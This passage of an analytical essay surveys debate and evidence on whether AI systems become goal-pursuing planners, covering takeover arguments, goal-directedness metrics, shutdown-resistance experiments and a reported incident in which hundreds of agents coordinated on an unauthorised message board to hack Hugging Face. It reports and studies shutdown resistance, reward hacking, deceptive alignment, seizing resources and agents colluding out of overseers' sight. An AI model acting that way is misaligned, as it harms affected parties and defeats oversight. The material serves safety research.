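Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is everything the model wrote in response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ when given $x$, and $R(y)$ is the score. Pretraining makes human text more likely, while this formula makes the model's own text more likely in proportion to its score. The score is used only after the model has written its response, to weight the update, so the model doesn't have to represent or predict it.

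Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two of them pass the test. Developers usually subtract the average score, here 0.25, from each attempt's score, so each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. In one successful attempt, the model followed a checklist that programmers often use, and in the other it predicted what several possible edits would do and chose the best. Both attempts get the same weight, and training strengthens whatever produced each of them, just as it can strengthen a Pong player that repeats winning moves without modelling the game.

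The variety of training tasks probably matters more than the type of reward. When a coding model fixes bugs that resemble old ones, a checklist works well, but comparing consequences helps most when something unfamiliar gets in the way. Training on thousands of different long tasks therefore favours planning more than training repeatedly on a few. A pretrained model can also learn to plan before any reinforcement learning, by imitating people who plan. A language model may therefore compare outcomes on one task and follow a routine on the next, and the dispute is over how widely models will come to compare outcomes.

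### Byrnes on where capability comes from

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AGI, thinks today's language models are mostly not consequentialist, but he takes little comfort from this. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will by default lie and steal whenever this serves its goals, and will not care whether anyone lives or dies.

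Byrnes starts from an AI that can run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences. Such a system would almost never succeed by choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. He claims that only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, as RL agents and planning algorithms do. The other is imitative learning, in which the system learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it.

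He thinks a search for whatever works is ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. Under such a search, "It's good if the human is happy" turns into maximising the probability that the human is happy, which forcibly drugging the human would do. "It's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". As evidence, he points to the long record of RL agents exploiting loopholes in their objectives before language models took over the field. He thinks imitation doesn't have this problem because the people it imitates are mostly not ruthless.

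Byrnes says that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation in pretraining and that RL adds little, citing several papers from 2025. Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than their pretrained versions on a single attempt at each problem, but that the pretrained models solved more problems when both were given enough attempts. Karan and Du got reasoning comparable to that of RL-trained models from pretrained models just by changing how they sampled the answers. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has.

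These results support the claim that RL sharpens existing skills, but sharpening can matter a lot on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one attempt in 38,000. At 99%, it finishes more than one in three. RL could produce that improvement without teaching the model any new kind of step. The papers also describe models from 2025 or earlier. One respondent to Byrnes's post objected that the share of RL in training keeps growing, so older results may not stay relevant for long.

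Byrnes's conclusion doesn't depend on RL staying a thin layer, though. He argues that if language models keep getting their power from imitation, they will never go far beyond what humans have already worked out, and ASI will come from another kind of AI. If somebody does get them far beyond human knowledge, he thinks it will be by giving them the full power of consequentialism, which will also make them ruthless. He expects ASI to come from a different kind of AI, broadly an RL agent that plans with a learned model, as he thinks the human brain does.

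### The sealed box

Byrnes explains the limit on imitation with a thought experiment. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new human data. People developed science and industry without outside help, with roughly the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors. Byrnes thinks language models as we know them would fail to do the same.

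His reason is that imitation is better at teaching a model what people know than how they learn it. A model can imitate Joe both before and after he spends a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But Byrnes doubts that it picks up Joe's way of learning well enough to invent a field that isn't in its data. He says notes in the context window (the text a model can take in at once) won't replace that learning, because models struggle with a large body of interlocking ideas that are all absent from their training. In his view, the models in the box would therefore have to keep updating their weights.

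The models then need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they keep whatever seems right, Byrnes expects errors to build up until the whole system goes badly wrong. So the ideas need to be tested against reality, and he thinks such a test amounts to an objective. Over centuries, training on that objective would overwhelm the human character that came from pretraining.

A respondent in the same discussion doubts the last step. He says developers could keep training the models' character as the models learn, and the models could check new lessons against the values they already have, as people often do. He puts the chance that a good character would survive at over 50%, though he is less sure about superintelligence. He also points out that people learn from many kinds of surprising observations, which looks like neither imitation nor pursuing a goal.

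Byrnes is probably right that open-ended learning needs some contact with reality, because a closed system has nothing to correct its errors. It is less clear that the influence of all other training must fade. If developers reserve 5% of every update for character training, its share stays at 5% however long the learning goes on, though nobody knows whether 5% would be enough. The box is also hard to use as a test of current models. A new theorem or drug from a model wouldn't refute Byrnes, since the model could have found it by going one step beyond existing human work.

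### Amodei's objection and the replies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that predictions of inevitable catastrophe from AI rest on a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist manner. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex.

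Amodei's explanation, in the passages that Lockwood reproduces, is that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from human text during pretraining. He thinks later training mostly selects among these personas and doesn't give the model a wholly new goal. He applies this view to reward hacking. Anthropic used to tell models not to cheat during training, but it now invites them to reward hack, on the grounds that this helps the company understand its training environments. A model that finds a loophole can then still see itself as good. If he is right, what a model learns from a reward depends partly on what earning it implied about the model's character.

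But Amodei accepts that training could produce dangerous agents. He thinks some AI behaviour will be coherent, focused and persistent, and that some of it will be destructive. He also agrees that models are becoming more coherent as they learn to complete longer tasks. He disputes the claim that this must end in catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent pessimists, replied that the number of goals makes no difference. His reply appears in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He said people talk about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips because the example is simple, and that one with the goal of making paperclips and staples, or with a hundred different goals, would lead to the same result.

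A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology* goes further and says that single-mindedness follows from the pessimists' argument. As its resources grow, a system with many goals devotes nearly all of those resources to the goal whose returns diminish most slowly. Suppose a system values the square root of the number of paperclips it has plus the natural logarithm of the number of staples, and each item takes one unit of steel. With 100 units, it does best by making 82 paperclips and 18 staples. With a million units, it does best by putting 99.8% of the steel into paperclips.

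This addresses the "single" part of Amodei's objection but not the "consequentialist" part. The calculation assumes a system that adds up the value of outcomes and chooses the option with the highest total, and Amodei doubts that training produces such a system. A model that plays a conscientious programmer, for example, may have no such total to maximise.

A programming agent could work in either of two ways, both of which are also found in people. It could look for whatever makes it most likely that the program gets written, and consider taking over more computers as one option. Or training could have shaped it to do the things that produce good code. This second agent could follow the argument for taking over the computers and agree that it would work, but it wouldn't act on the argument, because training never shaped it to act on arguments like that.

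Mowshowitz doesn't expect the shaped kind of behaviour to last. He argues that a model's psychological complexity compensates for its limitations, so a sufficiently advanced AI should "get over it" and act close to optimally. Chess partly supports this, since Leela plays better with search than without it, but its policy alone is already very strong. Mowshowitz also argues that a system that follows virtues or rules, rather than consequentialism, could still seek power if it concluded that it ought to become more powerful.

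Other pessimists say it hardly matters how today's models work. In their view, planning by consequences is so effective that if one company builds a powerful AI without it, another can build a stronger AI with it. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what people will choose to build. Amodei's observation about current models could still be right, in which case the personas would be a good reason to study how training shapes character.

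### Whether training produces a lasting goal

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a more precise objection. It accepts that developers are building goal-directed systems out of language models. A model that keeps helping its user when tools break and code fails is goal-directed in much the same way as a laboratory rat that finds a new route to a lever. But the essay doubts that training gives a model *Consequentialist Planning*, which it defines by two conditions. The model must have preferences about the world that stay the same across training episodes and extend beyond the end of the episode, and it must choose its outputs because they best satisfy those preferences.

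The difference comes down to the order of two phrases. Let $e$ be a training episode and $O$ an outcome:

$$\forall e\ \exists O:\ \text{the model pursues } O \text{ in } e$$

$$\exists O\ \forall e:\ \text{the model pursues } O \text{ in } e$$

The top line means that the model pursues some outcome in every episode, though it might book a meeting in one and answer a research question in another. The bottom line means that it pursues the same outcome in all of them. According to the essay, arguments that useful AI must be goal-directed support only the top line, while two leading stories of AI takeover depend on the bottom one.

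One story is *deceptive alignment*, which the safety researcher Evan Hubinger has set out in most detail. A model acquires a long-term goal that its designers didn't intend and behaves well in training because this serves the goal. The case for it is that a goal with no limits is supposedly simpler for a network to represent than one with restrictions, and that a vast number of unintended goals would lead to good behaviour in training, while wanting whatever humans value is only one goal.

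The essay responds that obedient and deceptive models both have to work out what the user is asking for and what training rewards, but a deceptive model also needs a permanent goal and a way to recognise when a takeover could succeed. It also argues that the large number of possible goals is no reason to expect deception, and borrows a parody from the researcher Quintin Pope to show why. An image generator could secretly draw a llama in its early layers and erase it before drawing what the user wanted, but the countless llamas it could draw are no reason to expect that it draws one.

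In the other story, from Ajeya Cotra, human raters make predictable mistakes, so a model can get more reward by working out what they will rate highly than by being honest. The model comes to value reward itself, and after deployment it seizes control to secure more. The essay objects that reward is a quantity in the training process with no clear meaning elsewhere. To want it after deployment, the model would have to extend the concept to something like a number stored in a particular data centre. A less ambitious model might flatter its raters wherever there are ratings and otherwise follow its existing habits.

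Pessimists can reply that even a temporary goal gives a model some reason to protect it, so we should expect temporary goals to become permanent. According to the essay, this confuses having a reason with acting on it. Someone who wants money has a reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people have stronger reasons not to. An assistant whose goals come from a wish to help its user may likewise have no interest in preserving those goals once the user moves on.

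The more damaging reply, made in the discussion under the essay, is that a takeover may not need a permanent goal. A typo in a prompt could give one copy of a model a harmful goal, and that copy could hack computers and give other copies the same prompt. A model that cares only about its current episode could also try to make it last as long as possible. The respondent concedes that deceptive alignment, as the essay describes it, does need preferences that extend beyond the episode.

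So *Two Tales* weakens the case for expecting hidden, permanent goals, but not for expecting consequentialist agents. A model can choose every action by its expected effects while taking its goal from the prompt. The essay predicts that models will form goals of this kind that extend beyond an episode, such as keeping a company profitable. If its argument holds, safety researchers should pay more attention to who sets the goals and how long the tasks last. The essay favors putting additional safety funding into misuse and structural risks over misaligned goals.

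### A planner in some tasks and not in others

Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott debate a middle position in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue. They agree that an AI able to complete a six-month machine-learning project must set objectives, test ideas and revise its plans. They disagree about whether such an AI, if the project needed more computing power, would also take over GPUs it wasn't supposed to use.

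MacDermott thinks it might never consider this. A system could choose chess moves by searching ahead and choose jokes by repeating ones it has seen, so it need not be equally consequentialist in everything it does. A system can also plan with only part of what it knows. A model might know how to break into a server but plan its research using only the kinds of step that research usually involves. It would be a very useful researcher without searching everything it knows for ways to reach its goal.

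Gillen answers that research trains the habit that would break this separation. Researchers repeatedly notice that they lack something and look for a way to get it. An AI that has learned to do this across thousands of different problems should do the same when it runs short of GPUs. He claims that in any novel six-month project he could find more than ten steps that differ more from the training data than getting the GPUs does.

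MacDermott's best counterexample is the *reversal curse*. A language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Because its recall depends on the direction of the question, a habit of looking for useful knowledge may not reach everything the model knows. Gillen agrees that some facts are harder to retrieve, but he thinks the model would still start searching, because searching is a general routine for when it is stuck.

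They then consider training a model to favour one scientist's research style. MacDermott expects this to change which ideas the model comes up with, even if other ideas would work better. Gillen expects a good researcher to notice after a few months that it never has certain kinds of idea, and to correct for this. The restriction would last only if it had become part of what the model was trying to achieve.

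If Gillen is right, an agent trained to plan well but never think of certain strategies will keep to that restriction less reliably as it becomes more capable. The dialogue doesn't settle the disagreement, and MacDermott admits he has no refutation of the claim about the ten steps. A practical test would be to train an agent on one kind of obstacle and see whether it gets round a very different kind by means that nobody rewarded.

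### Programmes that aim at planners directly

Some researchers don't want to leave planning to chance. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, set out a design in 2022 that he later called *objective-driven AI*. The system uses a world model to search for the actions with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_t = f(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

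Here $a_t$ is an action, $s_t$ is a predicted state, $f$ is the world model and $C$ is the cost. The designers build in part of the cost, and another part is a learned estimate of future costs. LeCun wants the built-in part to include guardrails, such as a high cost for injuring people. The design also includes a fast mode that acts without searching, which the system can train to copy the results of its own planning.

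This is a consequentialist process by construction, so nobody would need to inspect its internals to know that it compares outcomes. LeCun's former group at Meta tested a version of the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm could then pick up and place objects by comparing the predicted results of its movements with a picture of the goal. LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, to develop AI based on world models.

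David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argue in their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data is running out as a source of progress. They want agents that learn from a continuous stream of their own experience, over months or years, with rewards that come from the world rather than from a rater's opinion of an answer. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. The user would help choose which measurements count, and the agent could adjust its reward when the user was unhappy with the results. Silver has left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

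Silver and Sutton therefore specify a consequentialist objective and leave the process to training. They expect their agents to learn to plan, but the reward alone wouldn't guarantee it. Byrnes argues that both programmes have an unsolved alignment problem, because nobody knows how to write a cost or a reward that a powerful optimiser won't exploit. For example, the health assistant might find it easier to interfere with the heart-rate monitor than to improve the user's health.

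In late 2026 both remain research programmes, and the leading general-purpose systems are still language models. But language-model companies use part of what Silver and Sutton recommend whenever they train on long tasks with checkable results. The present approach and its proposed replacement are therefore less distinct than Byrnes's either/or suggests.

### What each side expects as the share of RL grows

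- Byrnes expects language models to stay limited by human knowledge. If more RL does take them far beyond it, he expects them to become ruthless.
- Amodei expects models to keep a mixture of humanlike motivations, with some behaviour that is coherent and dangerous. Training for character should make a visible difference.
- *Two Tales* leads one to expect models that pursue longer and harder goals but still take those goals from the prompt, with no single aim behind them all.
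- MacDermott expects uneven planning, strong in the tasks that developers train and patchy elsewhere. Gillen expects habits learned in research to carry over to obstacles of every kind.
- A commenter on Mowshowitz's review expects RL on research to produce an AI whose main drive is to do research, with any longer-term aims built around that.
- Silver and Sutton expect agents' own experience to outgrow human data as the main source of their abilities.

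## Testing whether an existing system is one

Evidence from existing systems could narrow these disagreements. Evaluators seldom know exactly what a company rewarded in training, so most tests start with a system's behavior, and a few also examine its internals. Each test can detect a consequentialist process only indirectly, through effects that other processes could also produce.

### Whether a goal predicts the behaviour

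If a scheduling assistant is trying to get meetings booked, assuming that it has this goal should help an evaluator predict what it will do next. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott and three colleagues turned this idea into a numerical measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

To calculate MEG, the evaluator writes the suspected goal as a utility function $U$, which gives every outcome a score. She then has to work out how an agent with that goal would behave, but agents can pursue the same goal with very different skill. So for each average score that an agent could reach, she takes the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. The randomness keeps out assumptions that have nothing to do with the goal. She then finds which of these policies best predicts what the system does, and compares its predictions with random guessing:

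$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $\Pi_U$ is the set of policies the evaluator built from the goal. $D$ is a decision, $|D|$ is the number of options available, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information the system has when it decides. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the system's actual behavior.

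Suppose the assistant keeps choosing between two messages, and 90% of the time it sends the one more likely to get the meeting booked. The policy that predicts it best also gives that message a 90% chance. With base-2 logarithms, which give an answer in bits, the score is

$$0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.47 + 1 = 0.53.$$

An assistant that flipped a coin would score 0, and one that always sent the better message would score 1 bit. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, or 0.19 with natural logarithms. The score measures the strength of the evidence for a goal. Ten choices at 0.53 bits each would typically favour "it is trying to book the meeting" over "it is choosing at random" by about 40 to 1.

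A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. It scores just as high for reliably defeating a goal as for reliably achieving one, so an assistant that sent the better message only 10% of the time would also get 0.53. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect next week only through tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. This could save an evaluator a lot of waiting, because a low score for tomorrow rules out a high score for next week.

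An evaluator who has no specific goal to test can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried both this search and the test for a specified goal on a small grid, where an agent had to reach a target without being blown off a cliff. As they widened the target from one square to four, the score for the goal of reaching it fell because more policies would have succeeded by luck, so a low score may just mean that the goal was easy. The score from the search stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target.

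A system's MEG score depends heavily on what the evaluator measures. If she measures only the system's own actions, any system that never varies gets the highest possible score, because it can always be described as wanting to act exactly as it did. This makes MEG close to useless for the text a language model writes. If she measures the wrong outcome, she can miss a goal completely. For example, the number of meetings an assistant books might give no sign that it is working to make its user dependent on it. She must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be intractable for anything large. Even from a high score, she can't tell how the system chose its actions, so an assistant that copies a good secretary could score as high as one that plans.

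### Whether a model uses the ability it has

A system that fails at a goal may not be pursuing it, or may be pursuing it badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with the best it could have done with the skills it has:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

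$R_\pi$ is the model's actual result, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ is the result of using its skills in full. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random stacking averages 14 cm, the model's actual towers average 17 cm, and full use of its skills would give 18 cm. The model then scores 0.75. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it uses the skills it has in full.

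All the tasks use three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

- *Information gathering*: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Measurements are typically off by about 10%, but the model can take as many as it likes.
- *Cognitive effort*: with the heights given, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: choose the two towers and then build them, while a fifth of the actions go wrong at random and a fifth of the status updates come with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
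- *Combined*: do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately, for example by asking a model only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by an agent that makes the same errors as the model in each skill but otherwise picks the best option. From this they calculated how well the model would do if it made full use of its skills.

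"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, run in March and April 2025. Most models did not make full use of their capabilities toward the goal they were given, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to choose which towers to build.

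The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a test of persistence, in which a tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score captures something about the model beyond the particular task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. The Gemini models mostly did better when Everitt and colleagues walked them through the same steps in one long conversation, so the length of the text doesn't fully explain the lapses.

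The scores are out of date. Everitt and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies, but these models now do most agentic work. The method is more durable, but it depends on models trying hard at the small tasks. If a model makes little effort on these as well as on the full task, the evaluator underestimates its skills and gives it too high a score. The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly might stop measuring to save time and so look unmotivated, even though it is strongly pursuing a different goal.

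### Whether the failures have a direction

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their error in two:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

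Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. An assistant that always books Tuesday when the client asked for Thursday has an incoherence of 0, because none of its error is variance. If it books a different wrong day each time, much of its error is variance.

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Hard questions take longer, which alone could explain this, so they also split the attempts at each question or repair into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate.

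As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks performed better overall, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

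Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If they're right, this counts against the more frightening predictions about consequentialist agents, but there are at least three reasons for caution.

Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model gets more reliable, as long as bias falls faster than variance. The measure also counts a rare failure as incoherent even if it is the same failure every time. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 90% of attempts and the same wrong answer on the other 10%. With squared error, one of the versions they used, its squared bias is 0.02 and its variance is 0.18, so its incoherence is 90%. A model that told the same useful lie in one run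 out of ten would get the same score.

The researchers give the last reason themselves. Their tasks had well-defined right answers, and they believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if an objective were badly specified. Reward hacking happens in those cases, so we can't infer from these results whether reward hacking will be coherent.

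### Whether the preferences are consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, seem to find the opposite. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, over and over, and fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and some random variation $\sigma^2$:

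$$\Pr(\text{choose } x) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $z$ is the difference between the two average utilities, scaled by their combined variation. $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, converts $z$ into the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$. If $x$ is worth 1 more than $y$ on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. A good fit means one ranking explains most of the choices.

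The fit improved with scale. A model whose preferences were random would have a cycle (preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$) in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had one in fewer than 1%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the expected utility of the possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more averse to having their preferences changed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

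Newer models show the same pattern. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with outcomes in four domains. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting.

A single ranking can fit a model's choices well overall even when some of those choices are inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues treat departures from the ranking as noise, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds structure in them. In one example, a model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. No single ranking can produce those choices, and such patterns remained with the prompt wording and option order fixed. The model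 may be using different rankings for different comparisons. This is compatible with a low rate of cycles, because many pairs drawn from 500 varied outcomes are probably so unequal that all sensible rankings would order them the same way.

The more serious problem is that answering "A" or "B" doesn't bring about either outcome. The full title of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a "utility-behavior gap", meaning that a model may state a preference consistently without being motivated to act on it. A consequentialist agent must both compare outcomes and act on the comparison. *Utility Engineering* mostly provides evidence that models can compare outcomes, while *The Hot Mess of AI* measures what happens over long stretches of reasoning and action. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still fail erratically, much as a poor chess player always prefers winning but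 loses in many different ways. So the two sets of results don't contradict each other, and neither is enough to classify a model.

### What happens when someone tries to stop it

A system that really pursues a goal should try to get round obstacles, and shutdown is the obstacle that matters most for safety. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown experiments, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of questions and told them partway through that asking for the next question would run a script that shuts them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

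Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explain the results. The models had a job to finish and a warning that they would be shut down, and it wasn't clear which took priority. A model that kept working may have misjudged what its user wanted and not cared whether it survived.

One of Palisade's variations helps to test this reply. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 avoided shutdown in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, as one would expect if unclear instructions had caused them to avoid shutdown before. But xAI's Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 72% of runs. Ambiguity could explain that figure only if the new instruction was still unclear to Grok 4. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, most of the results for the remaining twelve models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

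A model that resists shutdown only because it wants to finish its task is still a concern, because Omohundro's chess robot would resist being turned off for the same reason. The important question is whether the model stops once it understands that its user wants it to stop. In a better experiment, researchers would tell the model that another copy will finish the job. If it still resists, it must have some reason besides finishing the job.

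*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future ones will, and that some future ones will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's data bear directly on only the first. A future system might resist shutdown in trivial cases where nobody has made the priorities clear, but still allow it when continuing would lead to catastrophe.

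The number of models found to resist also depends on what the evaluator counts as resistance. A grading guide in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts pleading, bargaining for a delay and guilt-tripping the user, but not offering to finish a task, export data or write handover notes. An evaluator using looser rules could mistake a conscientious assistant that wraps up its work before stopping for one that is trying to avoid being stopped.

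### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This is better evidence than a laboratory test in one respect, because nobody designed the situation to provoke the behaviour. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, investigate at its offices for six days. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

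*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the company noze, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked in ExploitGym, the test they were taking.

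This looks like large-scale goal-directed behaviour. The agents got round barriers, shared out work and kept going for days, and learning how the scorer works is a natural intermediate goal for any system pursuing a high score. The behaviour also fits poorly with the prediction in *The Hot Mess of AI* that long tasks end in scattered failures. The message board may have helped the agents avoid such failures. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many attempts reduces variance, and agents that read each other's messages could have a similar effect by correcting each other's mistakes.

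But the 700 agents don't count as independent pieces of evidence, because a language model tends to continue whatever is in front of it. An agent that read a board full of plans for an attack may have joined in without weighing the consequences. The incident also doesn't show that the agents invented their methods on the spot. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May onwards. If some of them earned reward while doing so, training may have strengthened the habit. The incident therefore doesn't settle whether planning habits carry over to obstacles unlike those in training, which was the central disagreement between Gillen and MacDermott.

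One objection to calling the agents "rogue", as many people did, is that the word suggests they abandoned their task for a purpose of their own, while their reported motive was closely tied to the test they had been given. One of the investigators gave a personal view of the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In a discussion of a post from that blog, a reader offered the simpler explanation that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, since hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help with that.

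The objection seems right about the agents' aims, but it doesn't make them less dangerous, since Hugging Face was hacked either way. The distinction does affect the remedy. If an agent has developed its own purpose, someone has to find out where that purpose came from, but if it is pursuing its assigned task by any means available, developers have to change what they reward and limit what it can access. Calling the agents "rogue" also draws attention away from the people who chose the task, the reward and the barriers.

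The investigation was narrow. Redwood Research says that almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, and that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so that they can find out why agents act like this. With that access, someone could repeat the test with a scorer that the agents already understood. If the agents had only wanted to know how the scorer worked, we would expect them to leave Hugging Face alone in the repeated test.

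### Whether the goal is in the system or in the description

All these tests assume that there is a fact about what a system is aiming at. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* denies that anyone can measure such a fact objectively, and its examples show why. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might want cheese, this brand of cheese, or something yellow, and its run fits all three. If the cheese is removed, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is as good as the best strategy. MEG then gives the mouse a score of 0, which is also the highest score any mouse could get in that maze.

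With two mice, the best move for each depends on what it thinks the other will do. The paper argues that this calculation soon becomes intractable, and that measures such as MEG avoid the problem only by assuming that other agents don't influence the one being measured. That assumption is clearly false for 1,200 agents that share a message board.

Looking inside the system doesn't necessarily help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. The paper reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A second program, given a network's weights, identified its task no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two networks can do exactly the same thing with their units in a different order, which makes raw weights a bad place to look. A system's activity while it works on a task is more promising.

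*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, found its way to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The researchers then trained small networks to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions got about 70% of squares right and usually placed the goal close to its true position. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed grid. The researchers could also predict the model's next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, against 0.1% for random guessing.

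So a description of a system's goals can match something inside the system, but the match is loose. The model's moves fit the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, at about 87%, so the reconstruction must leave out some of the information the model uses. Arghal and colleagues also found that the moves didn't change when they altered the activity in a single layer, but did when they altered every layer at once. It is therefore unclear whether the model uses the reconstructed map to choose its moves.

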